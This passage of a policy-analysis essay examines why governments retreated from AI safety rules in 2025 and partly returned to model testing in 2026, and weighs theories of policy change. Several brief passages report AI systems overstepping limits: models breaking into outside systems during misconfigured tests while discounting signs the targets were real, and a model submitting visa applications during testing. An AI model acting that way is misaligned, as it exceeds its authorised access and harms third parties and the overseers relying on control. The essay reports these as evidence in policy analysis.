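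Mistral's dealings with Microsoft also weakened the national-champion argument. Bertuzzi (2024) found in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while asking for looser rules so that Europe could have its own AI industry. Microsoft invested only €15 million, in February 2024, and Mistral remained an independent French company. By January 2025 it was the only European start-up still plausibly competing with OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025), so Macron had even more reason to protect it when he hosted the Paris summit.

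French experts advising the government also put less weight on catastrophe than the Bletchley signatories had. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which included O and Mensch, wrote in *AI* (2024) that existential threats were "still hypothetical and may never materialize". It warned instead of a "historic downgrade" if France missed the AI revolution, and calculated that AI could add €250–420 billion to the country's GDP within ten years. These statements seem to imply both a low p and a high C, although the members were talking about current systems when they ruled out the end of humanity, and few experts would have disagreed with them about those. They also wanted France to be able to test the most advanced models and proposed a world organization that would set binding standards, which was a good deal more than Macron was asking for.

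### Britain's missing bill and missing signature

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By February 2025, anonymous Labour sources had told *The Guardian* that ministers would not publish the AI safety bill before the summer because they wanted to please Trump's administration (TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked whether the bill was missing because of criticism from Vance and Musk. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that press reports presented the delay as one of several moves meant to bring Britain closer to Washington and avoid tariffs.

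Ministers also had domestic reasons to wait. They had spent the winter telling regulators not to hold back investment, so introducing a bill about frontier models would have been awkward. Both motives would produce the same delay, so we can't tell from the delay alone which mattered more.

The Paris statement, which Britain and the United States did not sign, is better evidence. The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders' declaration* (2025) cites reports that Britain would stay out after the Americans objected to the wording, which is said to have included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Downing Street instead said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with "harder questions" about national security, and it denied that the decision had to do with the United States (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security'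 concerns* (2025)). Law Gazette accepted this explanation and concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because it found the text too weak and America because it was hostile to regulation.

Downing Street's complaint was fair, because the statement contains almost nothing about dangerous capabilities, and Kyle focused his Munich speech on the same dangers three days later. But a government that finds a nonbinding text too vague can usually sign it and ask for more. The complaint also explains only one of Britain's refusals. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, Britain and the United States declined all three statements offered in Paris, including one on workers' rights and one on autonomous weapons.

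Other small signs point the same way. According to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, Politico noticed that several wording changes on the British institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech. Britain and the United States also jointly suggested a new name for the international network of safety institutes, but Rachovitsa reports that the other members rejected it. The head of South Korea's institute said of the two countries' new policies, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear." The network later changed its name anyway, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

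British ministers were probably accommodating Washington, at least in part. Pinsent Masons pointed out that Labour was pursuing growth and hoped to benefit from Trump's new trade policy, and in a later technology deal the two governments described AI as offering "limitless opportunities" (Pinsent Masons). However, most of the visible concessions were minor. Britain dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name and declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, but it kept its large testing program and helped lead the network's joint tests, which the United States skipped. The bill is the one concession that may have mattered for safety, but ministers also had stronger reasons of their own for it than for the others.

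### The G7 statement

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Alberta and issued a *Statement on AI for Prosperity* that does not contain the word "safety". Kraus found that the leaders worried most about the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. They did not mention deepfake fraud or biological weapons. They attached a road map to help small businesses adopt AI.

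Two years earlier, the G7 had asked developers in a code of conduct to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. In 2024, its leaders invited Pope Francis to speak about AI, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The change was therefore large, but it was also partly a return to an older habit, since the G7 had mostly celebrated AI in its statements from 2016 to 2018.

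The seven leaders ranged from Labour's Starmer and the Liberal Mark Carney, who was the host, to Meloni and Trump. Their statement is weak evidence that all seven governments turned at once, because G7 leaders normally publish only what all of them accept, so one determined member can keep a topic out. The statement would look much the same if six of them had wanted a paragraph about safety and Trump had refused. It is good evidence only that none of the others thought the paragraph was worth insisting on.

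### American pressure on other countries' rules

The same problem affects the whole comparison, because countries are useful as separate cases only if each makes its own decisions. In 2025 the United States was threatening many of the others with tariffs.

Some of the threats concerned technology directly. Days after taking office, Trump called European fines on American technology companies "a form of taxation". In February he told officials to prepare tariffs against foreign measures that discriminated against these companies, and Kraus reports that his administration later lobbied against carrying out the AI Act. A former drafter of digital rules told French legislators that ex-colleagues at the State Department had spoken of an order to block European digital laws (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*). This account is secondhand but fits the public record. The clearest demonstration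 came in June 2025, when Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services and the Canadian government scrapped the tax two days later. The tax had nothing to do with AI safety, but any minister thinking of regulating American AI companies could infer that doing so might also bring trade retaliation.

American pressure on allies distorts the comparison between them and the United States. Suppose, using invented numbers, that growth and competition move every government 3 points away from safety, party politics moves the United States another 4, and American pressure moves its allies another 2. The United States then moves 7 points and its allies move 5. Someone who treated the allies as independent would attribute 5 points to growth and competition instead of 3, and only 2 to party politics instead of 4.

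Pressure doesn't explain every foreign decision that pleased Washington. The European Commission's withdrawal of its liability directive became public just after Vance's speech in Paris, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, denied giving in to him. Her denial is credible because the withdrawal was part of a yearly work program that the Commission adopted on the day Vance spoke, so officials must have prepared it earlier. France had also been questioning the directive since before Trump's election. Macron's promise in Paris to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" (Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*) could reflect either pressure or ordinary competition. At the same summit he also defended regulation, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

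American influence had also helped create the earlier concern about safety. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the G7's code of conduct was "built heavily upon" promises companies had made to the White House. The United States founded the network of safety institutes too. So some allies may have cared less about safety in 2023 than their signatures suggest, and may have returned to their own preferences in 2025 when Washington stopped asking.

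Most countries depend on American models, which gives the United States leverage beyond tariffs. In June 2026, after the United States blocked foreigners from using the most advanced models, Macron asked American companies and G7 leaders for a way around the ban (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

France resisted rules for frontier models in November 2023, even though President Biden was urging other governments to take AI safety more seriously. This case is important because Trump cannot have caused France's resistance.

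### Republican and Democratic states

American states allow a comparison within one country. They share national parties, an investment boom and a rival in China, but different parties govern them. If Republicans opposed AI regulation on principle, Republican states should have stopped passing it in 2025.

Some American states still regulated AI in 2025. Texas passed its Responsible AI Governance Act, and Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots. The Texas law is narrower than an earlier bill that Ted Cruz had attacked. It bans AI designed for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, and it treats discrimination as a violation only if it is intentional. Neither law has much to do with catastrophic risk.

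The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts nine state measures that would make frontier developers publish their safety practices. Democrats had proposed four, Republicans had proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. Utah's version would also require plans for protecting children. Republicans were as willing as Democrats to propose such rules, although nine is a small number and a legislator can introduce a bill without expecting it to pass. The two measures that had become law were in California and New York, both run by Democrats.

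California adopted binding rules for AI developers in the same months that the federal government was moving away from them. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law is much lighter than SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms, but it is stricter in some ways than the federal rules Trump had revoked. Newsom signed it even though his state had more AI companies to lose than any other.

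In Colorado, Polis moved the other way and came to support the federal moratorium, which would have covered his own state's law against algorithmic discrimination. When he signed that law in May 2024, he worried about its effect on the industry and said he would prefer a national approach, so his position also predates Trump's return.

Differences in responsibility explain the gap between Washington and the states better than party does. A governor does not have to beat China or keep the national stock market up, so the downside of a rule looks smaller to the governor of Texas or Utah than to the president. Voters do expect a governor to protect children from dangerous chatbots. But the states aren't independent cases, because they copied language from the California and New York laws and, since December 2025, have faced Trump's order threatening lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

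### Direction, timing and intensity

The desire for economic growth and the fear of falling behind best explain why governments turned away from AI safety. This explanation fits the center-left governments of Britain, Canada and Australia, the center-right government of Japan, and France even before Trump returned to office. Fading attention to AI risk does not explain France's position well, because Macron's government opposed rules on AI models within days of the Bletchley summit, when official concern was near its peak. Company influence explains some details, such as France and Germany's insistence on regulating uses of AI instead of models. But companies could influence them so quickly because both governments already wanted a domestic AI industry.

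The American election explains why so much happened in the first weeks of 2025. Without it, Britain would probably have signed the Paris declaration, and the G7 might have kept a paragraph about risk. The election cannot explain the European decisions of 2023, and its role in Australia's change of policy at the end of 2025 is unclear.

Party politics mainly affected how strongly governments turned against AI safety. Several governments delayed rules, diluted them or let them lapse, but only the United States revoked existing rules for frontier developers on a new president's first day. It was also the only one of the eight where those rules came from the president's opponent, Joe Biden, and its hostility stood out because of that association. Being Republican was not enough to produce it, since Republican legislators proposed many frontier bills themselves.

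## What the return of model testing in 2026 shows about the causes

In 2026 the Trump administration took up government review of frontier models before their release, an idea its officials had mocked the year before. The president, his party and the country's main rival were the same as in 2025, so none of them alone can explain the change. This makes 2026 a cleaner test of the causes than a comparison between countries, which differ in many ways. The test's main flaw is that Sacks left his White House post about two weeks before officials began to react to new evidence of danger, so the effects of his departure and of the evidence are hard to separate.

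### Mythos

Sacks announced on 26 March that he was stepping down as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. As a special government employee, he could work no more than 130 days in any 12 months, and he said he had reached the end of his time, Bose reported for Reuters. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is also a member, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

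In April, Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model that could find flaws in software and exploit them without human help. According to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, Mythos easily found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the Linux kernel, which runs on many of the world's servers. Anthropic kept the model from the public so its partners could repair their systems first.

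The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the model. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, confirmed on television that they had gone through "the cyber risks" (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks had warned that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 trillion on an average working day, and private alternatives could not handle all of that.

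Bank leaders had raised similar worries for years, but Bessent was now hearing them with a new demonstration as evidence. Bank leaders were also more credible to a Republican administration than AI safety groups, because it was hard to accuse a bank of being a front for effective altruism or of trying to keep start-ups out of the AI market.

Vance became more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos. He then held a call with Musk, Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft, and told them, "We all need to work together on this." Mythos confirmed a fear he already had, since he had told Douthat a year earlier that the country might "very soon" have no cybersecurity.

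In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The next day Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was considering an order under which companies would release new models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as Goldman reported. Such an order would have been far stricter than Biden's rules, because the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, saying Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

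### The order Trump postponed

Officials drafted an order much milder than Hassett's idea. Under the draft, companies could volunteer their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated that they supported it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. Lawfare recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

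White House officials thought they had Sacks's support because he had taken part in a review of the draft that week. But he began to object on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the staff. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the call "derailed" the order. Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down in the race with China. He also feared that a later administration would make the voluntary system mandatory.

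Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke with Trump in the hours before the signing. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reported that Musk denied stopping the order. According to Semafor, the campaign succeeded because it appealed to accelerationists inside the government, including officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff. Hassett runs the council, so he and Vance, two of the officials who had shown the most alarm in public, both had staff who sided with Sacks.

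Some obstacles were more ordinary. Several chief executives could not come at such short notice. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests, and companies wondered why the Treasury had such a large role. Trump had little enthusiasm for the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

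Trump's public reason was that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. This is a weak objection to the draft itself, since any company that feared losing time could have declined to take part. It makes more sense as an objection to what the draft might become. Sacks had a point there, and the law firm Skadden later said much the same of the signed version, writing in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that a voluntary framework could provide a foundation for more substantial oversight.

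Many of Trump's supporters wanted that oversight. In the week of the postponement, more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The day after he backed out, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79% favored government safety tests before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and few people would oppose stopping a national security threat, so these figures probably overstate how strongly voters feel. Even so, they make it hard to argue that Trump was following his party's voters.

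### The order he signed

The revised order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days to review a model, instead of 90. Industry officials had asked for 14, so they got most of the cut they wanted. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change and a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter window and the voluntary design, while others had pushed to make the reviews compulsory.

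Under the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". Because partners often get a model well before the public does, the government could see it earlier than the month before public release that Fortune (2026) described. Much of the rest of the order is about defending computer systems. For example, the Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs.

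Sacks praised the order for ruling out an "FDA for AI" and said it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). This goes further than the order's text, which only states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes compulsory licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could issue a different order, so his original fear about the voluntary system also applies to the version he praised.

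### Restrictions on Anthropic's models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration took a much more forceful step, using export controls to bar all non-Americans from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. On 26 June the company said it could offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted all the restrictions.

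Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) concluded that the government was regulating powerful AI in a way it had previously said it wouldn't. It also argued that restricting a model just before release does nothing to slow the development of stronger ones, and that shutting out foreigners also shuts out allied testing institutes that could help measure the danger.

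The quarrel with Anthropic may have made the restrictions harsher, but it does not fully explain them. In the spring the White House had opposed the company's plan to expand access to the original Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Kahn noted that it did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. But there were real grounds for concern about Mythos, since unauthorized users had already gained access through an outside vendor. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June, reportedly at the government's request.

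### The September accord and the December deadlines

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had broken into other companies' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed four such cases, all from cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. It judged that the models had discounted signs that their targets were real.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The signatories promised to prevent their systems from hacking or accessing other systems "in unintended ways" and to let independent auditors check whether the systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and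 Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves room for future laws or regulations.

Politics probably affected the timing. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the administration kept working on the accord after the election. On 3 December the six signatories and its AI task force agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and to aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire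 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which suggests that officials now classify the problem as one of national security. In October the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The accord relies on auditors hired by the companies rather than on the government's own testers at CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026.

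### Which causes had changed

A cause that stayed the same between 2025 and 2026 may still explain why policy moved so little.

| Proposed cause | Change from early 2025 to mid-2026 | Predicted effect on testing | Did testing policy move that way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' beliefs about risk | Higher estimate for cyberattacks | More | Yes |
| Party politics | Same president and party | None | No, though officials avoided Biden's language |
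| Hostility to effective altruism | Stronger | Less | No, except briefly in May |
| Technology money and advisers | Sacks out of office; donations larger | Unclear | The form of the June order fits |
| Rivalry with China | Much the same | None | No, though Trump cited it in May |
| Need for growth | More dependence on AI | Less | No |
| Attention to AI's dangers | Higher after Mythos | More | Yes |

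Two of the causes had grown stronger since 2025. By the spring of 2026, AI investment supplied about a third of American growth, and Hegseth had denounced effective altruism by name. The administration still moved toward testing, so neither cause was strong enough to outweigh clear evidence of danger, although both may have weakened the response.

This episode makes it hard to tell the effect of higher risk estimates from the effect of greater attention, because Mythos raised both at once. The episode was also a focusing event, which can make officials act on a danger they had already accepted. The best evidence that beliefs changed is that Bessent and Powell warned the banks at a closed meeting, which would be a poor way to win credit with the public. The restrictions in June also interrupted sales of an American company's newest products for nearly three weeks, and a government that only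 wanted to appear active could have chosen less disruptive measures.

It is less clear that officials had to abandon their earlier views to do any of this. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes them as realizing in the spring of 2026 that fears they had sneered at were justified. That description fits Sacks's camp, which had made fun of such fears. But Lutnick had put cybersecurity first on his list of "demonstrable risks" in June 2025, and the White House proposed testing frontier models for cyber threats a month later. Mythos met Lutnick's standard by demonstrating the danger. Many officials may have changed their sense of urgency more than their principles.

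### Sacks's departure

Alternatively, policy may have changed because its main opponent had left. Sacks lost his post on 26 March, and officials were meeting the banks by the second week of April. The two events were too close together to tell from the dates alone which of them mattered.

The official explanation for Sacks's departure was the legal limit on his working days, which had nothing to do with Mythos. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) notes that the limit raised questions about why he was still in the job after more than a year, so somebody may have chosen the timing. But there is no evidence that AI testing was the reason, which makes it a little less likely that his departure was an effect of the new policy.

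The administration does not seem to have softened immediately after Sacks left. Platformer cites an April report that officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, which continued the campaign against state laws that Sacks had led. Bessent, Vance and Hassett turned to the dangers of frontier models in reaction to Mythos.

Sacks's departure probably did affect who wrote the new policy. Trump's December 2025 order on state laws gave Sacks's office a role in every operative section. In the June order, the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work on frontier models. They consult Kratsios, among others, and the order gives no role to an AI adviser. Bessent, whose department had little to do with AI policy in 2025, now described himself as "one of the point people". Security and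 financial officials might have found it harder to take charge if Sacks had still been responsible for AI policy.

Most likely, Mythos put testing on the agenda, and Sacks's absence made it easier for security agencies to lead. If he had stayed, the April meetings would almost certainly still have happened, because the Treasury did not need an AI adviser's permission to warn banks. But the May draft might have had a shorter window from the start, or might never have reached Trump.

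### Influence without office

Two months after leaving his job, Sacks took one morning to stop a draft that several agencies had negotiated for weeks. He no longer had authority over it, but the president, who disliked regulation, would still take his call.

The May episode supports part of the case that technology investors shaped policy in 2025. Sacks's official title was useful to him but not essential, so a count of industry people in government underestimates the industry's influence. Musk and Zuckerberg held no government office with power over the order either, and both run companies that build frontier models. The episode is better evidence of influence than any donation, because reporters could establish what officials had planned, who intervened and what changed afterward.

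It also shows the limits of that influence. Trump's advisers revived the order within days, and he signed it less than two weeks after the postponement. Sacks got the review window shortened but did not eliminate the review. After the postponement, two White House officials described three camps in the West Wing, one of which favored lighter regulation to help companies compete with China (TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026)). A call from Sacks could temporarily shift the balance between the camps, but the officials who feared cyberattacks stayed in their jobs and continued to receive classified briefings.

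The industry was also divided, as it had been over SB 1047. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had built the models that caused the alarm, supported a review, and at least some of their rivals opposed it. Industry pressure is therefore a poor predictor of policy unless one knows which companies the president listens to.

### Cyber risk or all catastrophic risk?

The June order is narrower than both Biden's order and Trump's Action Plan. It defines the models it covers solely by their ability to hack. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons or contain the word "safety". If officials had thought that Mythos made every AI catastrophe more likely, they would have had good reason to include engineered pathogens too, since the same developers build the models and the same testers could examine them.

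This suggests that officials raised their estimate of one risk and left the others unchanged. That could be reasonable, since strong hacking skills are direct evidence about cyberattacks and only indirect evidence about biology. But Mythos was also evidence that dangerous abilities of any kind can arrive before governments are ready. The case for waiting in 2025 depended on having time to react after warning signs appeared, and few officials seem to have asked whether they would still have that time with pathogens.

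Some of the interest in early access had little to do with preventing harm. The NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and Chatham House cites reports that the agency also used the model in operations against foreign adversaries. An agency that wants a powerful new hacking tool before anyone else will favor a month of early access even if it thinks the risk is low.

The incidents of the summer brought the administration closer to the subject of loss of control. The promise that AI systems will not break into other systems in ways nobody intended concerns control, as does the October instruction on rogue behavior. But officials have treated these incidents as product faults that companies should report and repair. In the same month as the accord, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". He seems to accept that models sometimes depart from their instructions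 but to reject the idea that they might one day do so on a scale that nobody can reverse.

### Whether a voluntary regime is a reversal

Goldman wrote in May that the administration was about to adopt many of the policies it had opposed. The order Trump signed is weaker than Biden's rules in one way and goes further in another.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
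|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No |
| What companies provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Early access to the model itself | Audits, internal controls and board oversight |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and evading human control | Cyberattacks | Mainly systems acting in unintended ways |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Officials may learn more from access to a model than from a company's report about it. Participation is voluntary, though, so they will learn nothing from a company that declines. Most leading developers already cooperate, partly to avoid stricter measures. The system therefore works best while companies expect that refusing would lead to such measures.

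In June they had reason to expect it. The government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models and so kept a finished product off the market, which Biden never did. It used export powers that predate the AI debate and published no standard that other developers could plan around. A company deciding whether to volunteer its next model now has to consider what happened to Mythos 5 as well as what the order requires.

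Washington therefore reversed its attitude to testing for cyber threats without restoring the rules it had scrapped. Its adoption of a cheap voluntary program, like CAISI's survival in 2025, is weak evidence of how worried officials are, because they could want such a program even if they thought the risk was fairly low.

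## How theories of policy change explain the turn

In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order, but the promise had no effect until he won the 2024 election. Other causes of the turn also depended on each other. Investors' proposals could not become policy without officials willing to adopt them, and fear of China hurt safety policy only when people blamed safety rules for slowing their country down.

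Political scientists have several general theories of how such causes combine, and four seem relevant to AI policy. All four are loose enough to fit almost any history after the fact, so they are more useful if they imply something about 2025 and 2026 that could have turned out false.

### Multiple streams and the 2024 election

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. Politics changes through elections, appointments and shifts in the public mood. Occasionally a new problem or a political change opens a "policy window". A policy entrepreneur, someone who puts a lot of time and resources into promoting an idea, can then attach a proposal to a problem while politicians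 are receptive.

The problems that drew policymakers' attention in 2025 were censorship, burdens on start-ups and China's progress in AI. Republicans had already promised in their platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had set out their objections to it. The 2024 election opened a policy window, an opportunity to change course, and David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz acted as policy entrepreneurs by pushing for that change.

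If Kingdon is right, it should matter a great deal whether a proposal is ready when the policy window opens. We would expect officials to adopt proposals that are already worked out quickly, and to have more trouble adopting others they want just as much.

In 2025, policies that had been prepared in advance mostly fared better than those that had not. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day, which took only one line in a list. Nobody had written a replacement, so he gave his advisers 180 days to produce one. The proposed ban on state AI laws was not in the Republican platform, reached Congress only that spring and failed twice. But seventeen Republican governors opposed it, so it might have failed even if its supporters had drafted it a year earlier.

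In 2026 Mythos opened a window by creating a new problem. CAISI was already testing models, and the Action Plan had proposed tests for cyber threats, so Trump could sign an order less than two months after officials met the banks. But the order left out tests for biological weapons, which the same plan had proposed and which were equally ready. A defender of Kingdon could reply that Mythos had drawn attention only to hacking, so only the cyber tests offered a solution to the new problem. That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily one can explain away a case that doesn't seem to fit the theory.

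Scholars have complained about this looseness for years. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, warn against mistaking Kingdon's metaphor for a model. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, but only 334 of them explicitly applied it. They acknowledge that critics have faulted such applications for not defining and measuring the main concepts consistently.

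At least two of the published applications concern AI. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* used the theory to analyze 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applied it to the Arab monarchies of the Gulf, where directives from the top, such as Vision 2030, fill much of the role that political competition has in Western democracies. The study counted economic diversification among the problems that AI was supposed to solve. Because the theory works equally well with and without competitive elections, it cannot explain much about why one particular election mattered.

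### Punctuated equilibrium

Kingdon was mainly interested in how new ideas reach officials. His theory is less helpful in explaining why policy often stays the same for long periods, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010, first published in 1993), Jones and Baumgartner try to explain both this stability and sudden change.

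One theory of policy change starts with a policy monopoly, in which a small group controls a subject through an institution that keeps outsiders away, and a popular idea protects the group from criticism. Outsiders often stay away because experts have convinced them that the questions are too technical. Eventually a rival persuades others to see the subject differently. People who had never cared about it get involved, and officials who had ignored it claim the right to decide. Each new participant attracts others, so a small disturbance can grow into a complete reversal.

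Under Biden, AI safety had some features of a policy monopoly. A fairly small network of specialists at NIST, RAND and a few nonprofits did much of the detailed work, and few politicians understood it well enough to interfere. Cruz and Sacks then described the same work as censorship and as a gift to China, and decisions moved to the new president's advisers. Jones and Baumgartner argue that the ideas that protect a monopoly best are those no serious politician can oppose, including patriotism, economic growth and independence from foreign domination. The winners in 2025 used all three. Jones and Baumgartner also note that technical expertise and inside contacts may be worthless once a dispute becomes an emotional public campaign, which is roughly what happened to the advocates who had concentrated on persuading elites.

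In a 1991 article, Baumgartner and Jones used "subsystem collapse" for changes that let in interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" (quoted in Hudson, in *Subsystem collapse*). The 2025 case is unusual because the interests that pushed their way in supported the industry.

The theory implies that policy should change most when both the description of an issue and the people deciding it change. Two of Biden's orders allow a rough test: his main AI order and his January 2025 order on federal land for data centers. Trump's advisers took charge of both, but Republicans had spent a year attacking only the main AI order. Trump revoked that order immediately, but kept the data center order until July and then replaced it with something similar. In Britain, Kyle changed how the government described its institute but left the same body in charge of testing, and the testing continued.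 Both cases fit the prediction, though Trump also had an obvious reason to support data centers.

The prediction also held in 2026. Banks described advanced AI as a threat to the payment system. The Treasury and the NSA took over much of the work, and policy changed within weeks.

Officials began to revise the January 2025 arrangement after about fifteen months, sooner than Jones and Baumgartner's theory would suggest. They write that the institutions created in periods of upheaval often last for decades.

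### Whether there was an equilibrium to break

One explanation is that AI policy was too young to have an equilibrium. Biden's order and the American institute were both little more than a year old when Trump took office, and Congress had written neither into law. Jacobson and colleagues describe AI policy between 2019 and 2022 as lacking settled coalitions, clear definitions of its problems and an obvious institutional home. Even in August 2025, two researchers interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) said it was still early days.

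If this is right, the turn is much easier to explain. Hardly anyone had a job, a subsidy or a legal right that depended on the reporting rules, so Trump didn't have to break up an entrenched monopoly. This would also explain why the EU's AI Act, a law backed by penalties and agencies, was much harder to undo.

Defenders of the theory could instead argue that the departure came in 2023 and that governments returned to an older equilibrium in 2025. Before 2023, including in Trump's first term, Washington had mostly promoted AI and regulated it lightly. The competing descriptions of AI also predate 2023. *Is technology governance changing* tracked how much attention Americans paid to three of them between 2017 and 2019: AI as innovation, as an ethical problem and as a contest between countries.

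Some evidence from Britain supports this. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the British government changed its approach to AI because it perceived a crisis and came to see the technology as a threat to humanity. That perception did not last, and the government dropped most of the language that went with it.

Reading the turn as a return to an older equilibrium is more convincing, since Congress never put much money into safety and most governments never passed binding rules. But this reading does not fully explain Trump's actions, because his attempt to stop states from regulating AI went beyond the policies of his first term. Analysts also risk choosing the equilibrium to suit the theory. If either safety or promotion can count as the normal state of AI policy, they can describe almost any change as a break or as a return.

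### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier's theory is meant for even longer periods. In *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), he proposed studying policy over "a decade or more", but AI safety had been on governments' agendas for little more than a year when Trump took office.

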